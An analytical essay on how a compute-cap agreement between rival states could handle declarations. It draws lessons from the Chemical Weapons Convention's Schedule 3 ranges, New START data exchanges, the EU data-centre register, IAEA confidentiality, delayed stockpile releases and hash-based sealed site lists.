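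Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers 17 chemicals, including phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare every plant site that produced more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals in the past year or expects to in the next. The state gives the site's name, owner and address, says what the chemical is for, and places the amount produced in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. Sites that produce more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection.

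Schedule 2 has tighter rules, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The site and inspection numbers in this table come from the OPCW's annual report (2025).

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| States declare a site above | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes |
| Inspectors may visit above | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
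| Amount declared for each site | Actual quantity, plus production capacity | One of five ranges |
| Minimum notice of an inspection | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Normal limit on its length | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | 229 | 374 |
| Sites inspected in 2024 | 42 | 10 |

The difference comes from the criteria for the schedules. According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a Schedule 2 chemical poses a "significant risk" to the treaty's purpose and is not made in large commercial quantities. A Schedule 3 chemical poses only "a risk", and industry may make it in large quantities. Strict rules for Schedule 3 would therefore burden ordinary bulk producers for a smaller gain in security.

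AI chips resemble Schedule 3 chemicals in that companies buy both in large quantities for ordinary business. But the chemical treaty's looser checks on Schedule 3 quantities are a doubtful precedent for a cap on compute. At Schedule 2 sites, inspectors specifically check that production levels match the declaration, whereas at Schedule 3 sites their particular aim is to make sure that nobody is producing Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. A company that made 5,000 tonnes of phosgene and reported the range for 500 would have filed a false declaration, but it wouldn't have made a weapon. Under a compute cap, the extra quantity would itself be the violation. The Schedule 3 approach is a better precedent for an agreement meant only to identify where the large sites are.

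The convention is no precedent for a national band, either. States also declare national totals for the production, import and export of each Schedule 3 chemical, and OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008) tells them to round the quantities to three significant figures, so 12,345 tonnes becomes 12,300. The ranges therefore hide only the output of individual plants.

Any OPCW member can ask for the list of declared chemical sites, with their names, owners, addresses and chemicals. The list leaves out the production ranges, which stay with the OPCW. This suits a chemical company with competitors, but a state that fears attack would rather share its data centres' capacity than their addresses.

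Britain's way of collecting the data would work well for compute. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) asks companies for the actual amount they produced, so the government holds an exact record behind each range. Small producers, importers and exporters must report too, according to the UK government's *Aggregate national data electronic declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* (2025). Their quantities count towards the national total, but reporting them does not automatically make a company subject to inspection. A compute agreement could treat small data centres the same way, so that State B could no longer shrink its total by splitting chips among many small buildings.

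Under the convention, a state also need not accept more Schedule 3 inspections a year than three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. This limit also covers inspections of plants that make various unscheduled organic chemicals. The same formula would give State B four inspections a year and State A six. If each list had two false entries, the chance of catching at least one would be 37% for State B and 19% for State A.

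### Seven in ten transfers don't match

Chemical trade offers a rare test of declared totals because the exporting and importing states both report the same goods. For 2023, states declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them (70%), involving 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports almost the same rate for 2019, with 581 mismatches among 817 transfers, and describes earlier years as consistent with this.

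These discrepancies are larger than rounding errors, because a mismatch counts only if one state reports a transfer above the threshold and the other reports nothing, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes.

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) gives mostly mundane reasons why two states' declarations of a transfer differ. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or read "1,500" as one and a half. A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states report it in different years. An exporter names a country that the goods only passed through, or an importer doesn't know what has entered its free port. Some states count weaker mixtures than others do. In one example, the exporter applies its reporting threshold to each trading company separately and declares 1.2 tonnes,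 while the importer declares 2.6.

AI chips would raise many of the same problems, since they pass through third countries and can take months to go from a factory to a working data centre. If states still disagree about 70% of these chemical transfers after more than 25 years of practice, a mismatch in a new compute agreement would be weak evidence of cheating. Negotiators could reduce mismatches by using ranges, but ranges would also hide some real errors.

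In another of the OPCW's examples, an exporter declares 55 tonnes of one Schedule 3 chemical and "<30 tonnes" of another, while the importer declares 20 and 32. The 35-tonne difference in the first chemical prompts a query, but the range given for the second does not. When the exporter checks its records, it finds that it booked 20 tonnes under the wrong chemical and actually exported 35 and 31 tonnes. The declared range was false, but this was discovered only because the exporter had given an exact figure for the other chemical.

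The 70% figure doesn't cover production ranges, because only one state reports what a plant makes. The best evidence on those ranges comes from inspections. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024, across all types of facility, and recorded no unresolved uncertainties about compliance. But 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 the inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Errors in declarations also led to three visits to sites that weren't open to inspection. Schedule 3 sites are rarely checked. With ten inspections a year for 374 sites, the average site would be inspected about once every 37 years.

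### Near the edge of a band

Unlike exact figures, bands have edges. If State B wants to look small, it has a reason to stop just below an edge, at 3.9 million H100-equivalents, or to appear to. It could leave new chips in a warehouse if the declaration counts only working ones, or rent computing power abroad if it counts only chips on B's territory. The incentive is much stronger if crossing the edge has a consequence, such as an inspection.

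The chemical convention has this kind of edge at 200 tonnes, but only 26 of the 400 declarable Schedule 3 sites were below it at the end of 2024, so producers don't seem to cluster there. They have little reason to, since an inspection is unlikely and lasts a day. Schedule 2 inspections are longer and more frequent, and half of the declarable sites are below the inspection threshold. That could be a sign of avoidance, but industry also makes Schedule 2 chemicals in small amounts, so the share may not reflect avoidance at all. Neither case is strong evidence of how a state with a strategic reason to stay small would behave.

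British rules at least stop companies from splitting production among plants on one site to declare less, because the plants' output is added together. Three plants that make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes of a chemical count as one site making 40 tonnes, which the company must declare. A compute agreement would need a similar rule for neighbouring buildings.

Crossing the edge of a band causes the opposite problem. If State B grows from 3.9 million to 4.1 million, a 5% increase, its declaration jumps from "1 to 4 million" to "4 to 16 million". State A, which has 12 million, could previously be sure of a lead of at least 3 to 1. Now, judging by the declaration alone, B could be ahead. A's intelligence services would probably know that B is still behind, but its newspapers and legislators might not.

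A band also hides a state's total least well just after the state enters it. Suppose the parties report every six months and A's analysts think B's total can grow no faster than 2.46 times a year. When B first declares 4 to 16 million, the analysts know it was below 4 million six months earlier, so they can conclude that its true total is now between 4 and 6.3 million. They can then project that range forward, so B's band may not hide much for the next year or so.

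Several rules could soften the jump. The parties could let a state that has just crossed a band edge volunteer its exact figure. They could also require two reports in a row above the edge before a state changes bands, though that would delay the warning if the growth were real. The Chemical Weapons Convention has another rule that seems worth copying. States declare the range of production they expect at each Schedule 3 site at least 60 days before each year begins. If a state declared in October that it expected to enter a higher compute band the next year, its rivals would have time to ask about it.

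Band edges also go out of date. The chemical ranges have not changed since 1997, although the OPCW records that member states have altered other parts of the annexes, for example by adding chemicals to Schedule 1 in 2020. Computing capacity, unlike the output of chemical plants, more than doubles every year at the growth rate used above, so a state would pass through a whole fourfold band in about 18 months.

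One solution is to keep the existing band edges fixed and add new bands at the top. Unlike the top band for chemicals, the top band for computing power must not be open-ended. If the highest band were "above 4 million", State A could grow from 12 million to 120 million without changing its declaration.

Alternatively, the parties could raise every edge each year in line with the world's total stock of chips. A state that grew at the average rate would then stay in the same band, so the bands would show which states were gaining on others, but not how fast they were all building. Raising the edges could also reveal slightly more than intended. If a state had declared 1 to 4 million and then had to restate that same total as 2 to 8 million under the new bands, readers would know that the true figure was between 2 and 4 million. Restating old figures therefore partly defeats the purpose of bands,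 although it makes exact totals easier to compare.

### When a total gives away one site

Statistical agencies have long had to publish totals without revealing individual businesses' figures. If a region has only two cement makers, each can subtract its own sales from the regional total and learn the other's. Agencies therefore usually want at least three contributors to any figure they publish.

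Three may be too few if one of them is very large. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a total when the largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it. The p-percent rule instead asks how closely a competitor could estimate the largest contributor. The competitor best placed to do this is normally the second largest, which can subtract its own figure and treat the rest as an upper limit on the largest one. The agency withholds the total if this limit would be within p per cent of the truth, which happens when

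T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here T is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest.

Suppose a small State C has three sites, of 300,000, 80,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of 400,000. If p is 10, the left-hand side is 20,000 and the right-hand side is 30,000, so declaring the total would reveal too much. Anyone who knows the capacity of the 80,000 site could work out that the largest holds no more than 320,000, which is less than 7% above its actual capacity. If C instead declared a band of 250,000 to 1 million, the same person could infer only that the other two sites together hold between 170,000 and 920,000.

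State B passes this test easily. If its second-largest site holds 110,000, the left-hand side is 990,000 and the right-hand side only 40,000. But the rule assumes a snooper that knows only its own figure, and a foreign intelligence service might have measured 19 of the 20 sites. A version for treaties would have to subtract everything the rival can plausibly measure, and few totals would pass it for long.

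Agencies also check whether readers could work out a withheld figure from other tables. Capacity bands carry the same risk. If an international body published a combined total of 13.5 million for the two states, and A published its own 12 million, readers could subtract to find B's figure of 1.5 million even though B had declared only a band.

Data centre operators in the European Union already report each physical site separately to a European database, and the public gets summaries for each member state and for the whole union. These include the number of data centres, their distribution by size category and their average energy and water efficiency, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). This comes close to publishing site bands without addresses. It would protect a country with hundreds of data centres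 quite well, but a country with only one in the largest category would effectively reveal that site's size band.

### Ceilings

A state can also declare only an upper limit. In 2010, Britain said that its stockpile of nuclear warheads would not exceed 225, and it later planned to cut the limit to 180 by the mid-2020s. In 2021, it instead raised the limit to 260 and stopped publishing the number of warheads it keeps operational or deploys on submarines. Officials stressed that 260 was a ceiling, not a target or the current stockpile. Independent analysts have estimated the stockpile at about 225.

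A ceiling suits a state that fears looking weak, because it states no minimum. State B could promise to hold no more than 4 million H100-equivalents without revealing whether it had 1 million or 3.9 million. Its rival could still work out a minimum from known data centres. A band describes capacity on a single date, whereas a ceiling also applies in the future, so a state that exceeds its ceiling without warning has broken a promise.

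Britain's experience suggests that raising a ceiling can cause as much alarm as moving into a higher band. When Britain raised its limit on nuclear warheads in 2021, critics treated the change as a build-up because the new limit was 44% above the planned one. Nobody outside the government could tell whether Britain had built any extra warheads, and no foreign inspectors check the limit. A declared compute ceiling would be as hard to disprove as a national total.

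Ceilings also work better for stocks that change slowly. Britain's limit is only about 16% above the outside estimate of its arsenal, and it can keep the same limit for years. If State B's computing capacity grew 2.46-fold a year, it would need a ceiling of 3.7 million H100-equivalents to last one year and 9.1 million to last two. The two-year ceiling would be six times B's capacity when it made the promise.

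## Giving full site lists in confidence and publishing only totals

A state can give its site list confidentially to its rival, or only to an international body so that the rival doesn't see it either. The published national totals would be the same in both cases, so people easily confuse the two arrangements.

In a direct exchange, State A and State B send each other their full site lists and publish only totals. In a confidential registry, each sends its list to an inspectorate, which passes on only the totals.

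| | Direct exchange | Confidential registry |
|---|---|---|
| What State A learns about State B | All 20 sites, with addresses and capacities | A total of 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| What the public learns about State B | The total | The total |
| Who compares B's list with other evidence | A's intelligence services | The inspectorate |
| Main risk for B | A uses the list against it | The list leaks |
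| Main risk for A | B's list is incomplete | The inspectorate misses something or covers it up |

A direct exchange keeps addresses from saboteurs, third countries and commercial competitors, but it gives B's full site list to its rival, which is also its most likely military opponent.

If the inspectorate keeps the site lists confidential but passes on exact totals, A still learns how large its lead over B is, though not how B's compute is divided among sites. To hide the size of the gap as well, the inspectorate would have to pass on only wide capacity bands, or just a finding that both states are below an agreed cap. A would then have to trust the inspectorate on nearly everything.

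### Six numbers from New START

Under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged data directly. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

Every six months, each government sent the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and bases. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number. The two sides also notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, and had sent more than 25,000 of these notices by early 2023. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they were told how many warheads were on each missile deployed there and chose one missile to check.

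The public got three totals for each country. Two of them appear below, where "launchers" means deployed missiles and bombers. The figures for March 2012 are from the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012).

| Date | US warheads | US launchers | Russian warheads | Russian launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
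| September 2011 | 1,790 | 822 | 1,566 | 516 |
| March 2012 | 1,737 | 812 | 1,492 | 494 |
| September 2022 | 1,420 | 659 | 1,549 | 540 |
| March 2023 | 1,419 | 662 | not published | not published |

The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen called the first release a huge disappointment in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. He had already estimated that Russia had 534 deployed launchers, only 13 more than the official figure. He wanted a breakdown by type of missile, which the two governments had published under the earlier START treaty.

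Between February and September 2011, Russia's deployed warheads rose by 29 while its launchers fell by 5. In a second article, *New START Data* (2011), Kristensen suggested that new three-warhead missiles explained part of the rise, but he couldn't tell where the rest came from. American officials, however, could look for the answer in Russia's database.

The treaty let either government publish the totals for both countries. Each could also publish details about its own forces, but needed the other's consent to publish details about the other country's forces. Washington had released Russian data under the earlier treaty, and Kristensen reports that it accepted Russia's demand to stop.

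The United States did publish a fuller account of its own forces. For March 2012, it listed 449 land-based missiles, 241 submarine missiles and 122 bombers, with figures for individual bases. It didn't say how the 1,737 warheads were divided among them, but Kristensen estimated the split by subtraction. Each bomber counted as one warhead, and the land-based missiles carried between 450 and 500, which left roughly 1,110 to 1,170 on submarines. He also worked out from one base's figures that two of its eight submarines were out of action on the day of the count.

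The same data revealed an oddity in the counting rules that nobody could have spotted from the total. Of the 122 "deployed" bombers, 36 were retired aircraft in storage in Arizona. The treaty allowed bombers to be deployed only at certain bases, so the official list assigned these 36 to a base in North Dakota that had no aircraft of that type.

By September 2012, the American totals had fallen by another 15 warheads and 6 launchers. This time Kristensen, in *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty*, had enough detail to conclude that the fall came from routine overhauls and the removal of old bombers from the count rather than real cuts. Russia never published comparable data, so outsiders still couldn't tell why its totals rose and fell.

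A compute agreement could copy the rule on publication. State A could then publish its own breakdown to satisfy its legislature without forcing State B to do the same. B would have to trust A not to leak B's list, but A would have some reason to keep it confidential, since B would hold A's list too.

### After Russia stopped

Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, but it did not send its database that March. The United States withheld its own in response, and in June it also stopped notifying Russia about the location and status of its missiles and launchers.

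The State Department nevertheless published the American totals for March 2023 and called on Russia to do the same. Russia did not, and this was apparently the last American release under the treaty, so publication continued for only one round after the exchange stopped. A government has little reason to keep publishing figures if its rival gives nothing in return.

In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include resuming data exchanges or inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, ending the legal duty to exchange data, which neither side had fulfilled for three years.

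Neither country could take back what it had handed over. That probably mattered little for missile silos, which satellites had photographed for decades. It might matter more for compute, because outsiders have not found all the sites. If State B gave State A its list and the agreement collapsed two years later, the capacities on the list would be badly out of date, but most of the addresses would still be correct.

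### Europe's confidential register

The European Union's database of data centres works as a confidential registry, though its purpose is environmental. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers each data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 500 H100-equivalents. Every year, operators report details including the site's name, owner, municipality, installed power, and energy and water use.

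The Commission can see the figures for every site, while each member state can see only those for sites on its own territory. The public gets only national and EU-wide summaries, which include total installed power. The top size category covers everything above 10 megawatts, so it would include both a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and one with a million.

National totals can still reveal the figures for a single site. The regulation allows the Commission to publish an average for one type or size of data centre only if it covers at least three centres, but it sets no such minimum for a country's total installed power. In the first reporting round, Latvia, Croatia, Hungary and Malta each had only one data centre that reported. Under the letter of the rules, each country's national total would be the figure for that one site.

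Poor coverage has been a bigger problem. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%, reported in the first round.

| | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
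| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Whole EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries had no usable reports. One of them, Estonia, had submitted data for three sites, but the assessment consultants left them out because the data were given as ranges and they needed exact figures. If a compute agreement let some states declare ranges and others exact totals, whoever added up the declarations would have the same problem.

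The 35% is uncertain. The estimate of 2,199 data centres includes an unknown number below 500 kilowatts, most of which don't have to report, so the response rate among those that do may have been higher. On the other hand, the estimate relies partly on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily, so the true number of data centres could be higher.

The reported data also contain errors. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that the Commission considers only 80% of them accurate and reliable. The assessment's averages look suspicious. The average data centre reported 17 megawatts of installed computing equipment, but only enough annual energy use to keep about 1.8 megawatts running. For the median data centre, the figures are 1.3 and 0.6 megawatts, which is much more plausible. Perhaps a few operators entered watts where the form asked for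 kilowatts. A few bad entries can distort a total, and a reader who sees only the total cannot find them.

### The fight over secrecy

In its first draft of the regulation, in December 2023, the Commission said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Schmidt and Joyner report that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope then both proposed the same article, which classified all information about individual sites as confidential. It appeared almost word for word in the final text. The Commission rejected the accusation of copying, according to AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026).

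The clause seems to conflict with the directive that the regulation is supposed to implement. The directive requires member states to make operators publish some facts about each site, including its name, owner and municipality, while the regulation requires the authorities to keep all information about each site secret. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the data-centre operators' trade association, acknowledges the contradiction and urges governments to follow the regulation.

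Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could also violate EU transparency rules, in particular the bloc's duties under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). In September, journalists took the matter to the body that reviews compliance with the convention, as they explain in Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026).

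Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. This is the standard argument for confidentiality, but the European experience supports it only weakly, since most operators didn't report even when promised secrecy. They may have doubted the promise. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes the second round of reporting as compromised by concerns over confidentiality. But the scheme was also new and some countries were slow to set it up, so it's hard to know how many operators failed to report because they feared disclosure.

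On 21 September 2026, the Commission proposed a compromise in which each data centre would have a public label, and Parliament and the member states then had two months to examine the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which grades each site from A to G on its total energy use and its water use, each divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. The first labels would appear by 15 August 2027. The law firm Philip Lee explains that, under an earlier draft, everything about a site that isn't on its label would stay confidential.

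Lighthouse Reports objects that the ratios conceal how much power and water a site uses, but that would be an advantage for a compute agreement. An energy efficiency grade reveals almost nothing about how many chips a building holds, so a state could publish some facts about each site while keeping its capacity secret.

### From companies to rival states

The European register relies on conditions that rival powers wouldn't have. The Commission doesn't compete with the operators, and courts can settle disputes about what it may keep secret. If a data centre in Sweden fails to report, the statistics get slightly worse, whereas if State B leaves one out, State A may conclude that B is preparing to break the agreement. Leaks would also be more dangerous between rival states, because an enemy might bomb a data centre, while a commercial competitor might copy its cooling system.

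The European scheme also requires less proof. Nobody has to audit the reports, though the drafters of the new rules want the Commission to consider partial auditing by the end of 2028. Data centres that exclusively serve defence and civil protection are exempt. A similar exemption in a compute declaration would again let states avoid declaring chips by transferring them to the defence ministry.

The register does show that a government can require companies to report their sites, which a state needs to do before it can declare anything. China has a national monitoring platform. The United States planned something similar for its largest clusters but dropped the plan after a new president took office.

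In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered machines in a single data centre that were joined by fast links and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second. In 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 101,000 H100-equivalents.

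In September 2024, the department's export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that restricts the release of companies' confidential information. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The list would have gone only to the companies' own government, so it would not have been a declaration in the sense used here. It would also have been short. If State B used the same threshold and all its sites except the largest were about the same size, its list would have one entry, covering 27% of B's compute. Still, the list would have given the US government official figures to declare if it ever joined an agreement. Without a similar list, American negotiators would have to ask companies for the data or rely on the same sales estimates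 as everyone else.

### Can an international body keep a secret?

The International Atomic Energy Agency comes closer than the European register to what a compute agreement would need. A state's neighbours don't see the details it declares to the agency. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the agency may share specific information only with its governing board and with staff who need it. It may publish summaries only if the board and the states concerned agree.

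The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have made the best case that such secrecy helps. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), they consider a government that has discovered another state's violation through spying. Publishing the evidence may expose the government's sources and methods, but if it keeps quiet, the violation goes unpunished. The government can avoid both problems by showing the evidence privately to an international body that can protect secrets and letting that body act.

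The agency had few means of handling such material until the early 1990s. After inspectors found that Iraq had concealed a large weapons programme, the agency improved its ability to receive and protect intelligence. In a closed session in February 1993, American officials showed its board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. Carnegie and Carson studied data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the reforms and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

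The second finding is hard to interpret because the Cold War had just ended and inspectors were gaining new legal powers, either of which could have discouraged secret programmes. The North Korean case also shows the limits of good evidence. The agency demanded access to the sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A more basic difference is that the governments Carnegie and Carson studied handed over secrets about others, whereas a compute registry would ask governments to hand over their own. Carnegie and Carson's book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) is a little closer to the compute case because it also covers trade and investment disputes, in which companies worry about revealing commercial data. They argue that protecting this information makes companies more willing to provide it. But the United States and Russia exchanged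 data on their arsenals directly. No pair of leading military rivals has given a third party full lists of their strategic assets and agreed not to see each other's lists.

States would have reason to hesitate before handing over full site lists, even in confidence. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the OPCW, the chemical-weapons inspectorate. The following year, internal documents from an OPCW investigation in Syria leaked to the public. In 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential International Atomic Energy Agency records in the 2000s, while the agency was investigating it, and used them to prepare answers for inspectors.

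If a rival had a 5% chance each year of obtaining the registry's list, it would have a 23% chance of obtaining it at least once over five years and a 40% chance over ten. The inspectorate could reduce the damage by keeping each state's list on computers that aren't connected to a network, and by letting staff see only the sites they are about to visit. But these measures would also make it harder for staff to notice patterns across sites, such as the same chips turning up at two of them.

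Staffing involves a similar compromise. After it emerged that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, the United Nations replaced their organisation with one that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing experts from governments. That made it harder for a government to direct an inspector, though presumably no harder to recruit one as a spy. State B would expect any inspectors from State A to report home, but A would have less reason to believe the results if its citizens couldn't inspect B's sites.

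### Checking a list that the rival cannot see

In a direct exchange, State A can compare State B's list with its own satellite images and look for missing sites. With a registry, only the inspectorate receives B's list, so it needs A's intelligence to make the same comparison. Carnegie and Carson's argument suggests that A should pass its suspicions to the inspectorate in confidence.

A could abuse this channel to reconstruct the list. Suppose A's analysts have already found 15 of B's 20 sites and suspect 30 other buildings, which happen to include the remaining five. If the inspectorate told A whether each building was on the list, A would know all 20 addresses after 30 questions.

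The inspectorate could instead check all 30 buildings and report only undeclared data centres. If it reported none, A would know that B had no undeclared data centres among those buildings, which is what matters for compliance, but would not know which five were B's declared sites and which were warehouses.

This works only if the inspectors' movements don't reveal which buildings are on the list. If they visited just the 25 buildings that weren't on it, anyone who followed their cars could identify the other five. They would have to visit all 30, or a random selection from both groups, and B would have to let them into ordinary warehouses to keep the addresses of its data centres secret.

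## Delaying a site list or opening it in stages

State B may not trust an inspectorate with its site list any more than it trusts State A. It could still agree to release the list after a delay, or to seal the list now and reveal the sites one at a time.

### How much a delay hides

If a state's compute doubles every T months, a figure that is d months old is too low by a factor of

2^(d/T)

An older Epoch AI estimate put the growth of the world's AI computing capacity at 3.3-fold a year from 2022, or a doubling about every 7 months. At that rate, a 12-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 3.3.

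Growth has since slowed. In late October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated a doubling time of nine months for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI says this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate. A November estimate that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year suggests that the stock also doubles about every nine months.

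| Age of the figure | Too low by a factor of (T = 7) | Too low by a factor of (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 6.3 |

With T at 9, State B's year-old total would be about 600,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1.5 million. But State A's analysts know that chip stocks are growing, so they would project the figure forward. If they thought B's stock had grown between 2-fold and 3.3-fold, they would estimate 1.2 to 2 million today. From a two-year-old total they would estimate 0.9 to 2.6 million, about the same range as an estimate from chip sales. So a delayed total works much like a capacity band that widens with age.

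A delay also does little to hide the ratio between two states that grow at the same pace. If both publish a year late, A reports 4.8 million instead of 12 million and B reports 600,000 instead of 1.5 million, so the gap is still 8 to 1. The old totals misstate the ratio only if one state is catching up. If B had grown fourfold in the year while A grew 2.5-fold, they would show a gap of almost 13 to 1, and a leading state that relied on them would feel safer than it should.

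### New chips at old addresses

Individual sites can grow much faster than national totals. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its timeline for Colossus 2 shows about 280,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025 and 1.1 million from July 2026. If a site list compiled in late 2025 were held back for a year, its figure for Colossus 2 would be too low by a factor of about four well before the list was published. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from no working chips in late January 2026 to about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April.

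Computing sites rarely move, so a missile planner with a year-old list would miss only the sites that had opened since. Many of those would be visible in satellite images during construction. A delay therefore helps a state hide its recent growth but does very little to protect it from attack.

A year-late list also gives no early warning. At the efficiency used earlier, an undeclared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. Even if the state then listed the site honestly, the list would reveal it eight months after the run had finished.

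Analysts can still expose lies in a site list published a year late by comparing it with satellite images from the date it describes, chip sales that companies have since reported, and the accounts of people who have left the programme. A state that expects this has some reason to be honest, but a plain delay also gives it a year to alter the list. If state A's analysts announced that they had found a hidden site, state B could add it to last year's list before publication. To prevent this, B would have to lock the list's contents on the date it describes, for instance with a cryptographic commitment, and publish the list a year later.

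### Warhead totals, years late

The United States has released the size of its nuclear stockpile late and on no fixed schedule. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it disclosed the totals up to 1961 in December 1993 and first declassified the size of its current stockpile in 2010. It released the figures for September 2018, 2019 and 2020 together in October 2021.

They showed that the stockpile had unexpectedly grown by 20 warheads in the year to September 2019, only the second increase since the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* suggests that the extra warheads might be a new low-yield type for submarines or retired warheads returned to the stockpile, but could not establish which. By the time anyone outside the government could ask about the increase, the stockpile had fallen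 by 55 warheads.

The government then refused requests for the next three years' totals before releasing them all in July 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) shows another rise, from 3,713 warheads in 2021 to 3,768 in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* attributes the recent ups and downs to warheads moving in and out of the stockpile for maintenance.

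Secrecy can also hide cuts that could reassure other countries. The official US series shows a fall from 7,853 warheads to 5,709 in the year to September 2007, a cut of 27%, but Washington gave no official figures for it until at least 2010.

These delays did little harm to outsiders' knowledge because the stockpile was changing slowly. Between 2017 and 2020 it shrank by less than 2%, so a three-year-old total was nearly correct. The federation's estimate for 2023 was only 40 warheads off. By contrast, a three-year-old compute total would be too low by a factor of 16 if T is 9. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about schedules than about the harm from delay. A government that can choose the length of the delay can also keep extending it, so a compute agreement would need to fix the release date in advance.

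### Sealing the list at the start

Arms-control experts have worried for decades that rivals need detailed lists to trust each other but won't exchange them until that trust exists. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 study by the US National Academies, adds that while states wait, they lose the chance to confirm what each side is building or dismantling. The problem would be worse for compute, because at the current growth rate about 60% of the world's stock is less than a year old.

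The study proposed that states hand over complete declarations early, in a form the other side can't read. One method is to encrypt each weapon's record with a separate key and release the keys one by one. Another uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Anyone with the text can compute the code, but it isn't feasible to recover the text from the code or to find a second text with the same code. The state hands over the codes first. When it later reveals a record, the other side recomputes the code and checks whether it matches.

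Each record also needs a long random number. Without one, a rival could guess likely entries, such as "Site 7, 80,000 H100-equivalents", and hash each guess until a code matched. The number of codes would reveal the number of records, so the study suggests adding dummy records if a state wants to hide that number too.

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten reduce the whole declaration to a single code. They join the codes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one code is left. The result is a Merkle tree, with the entries at the bottom as its leaves and the final code as its root.

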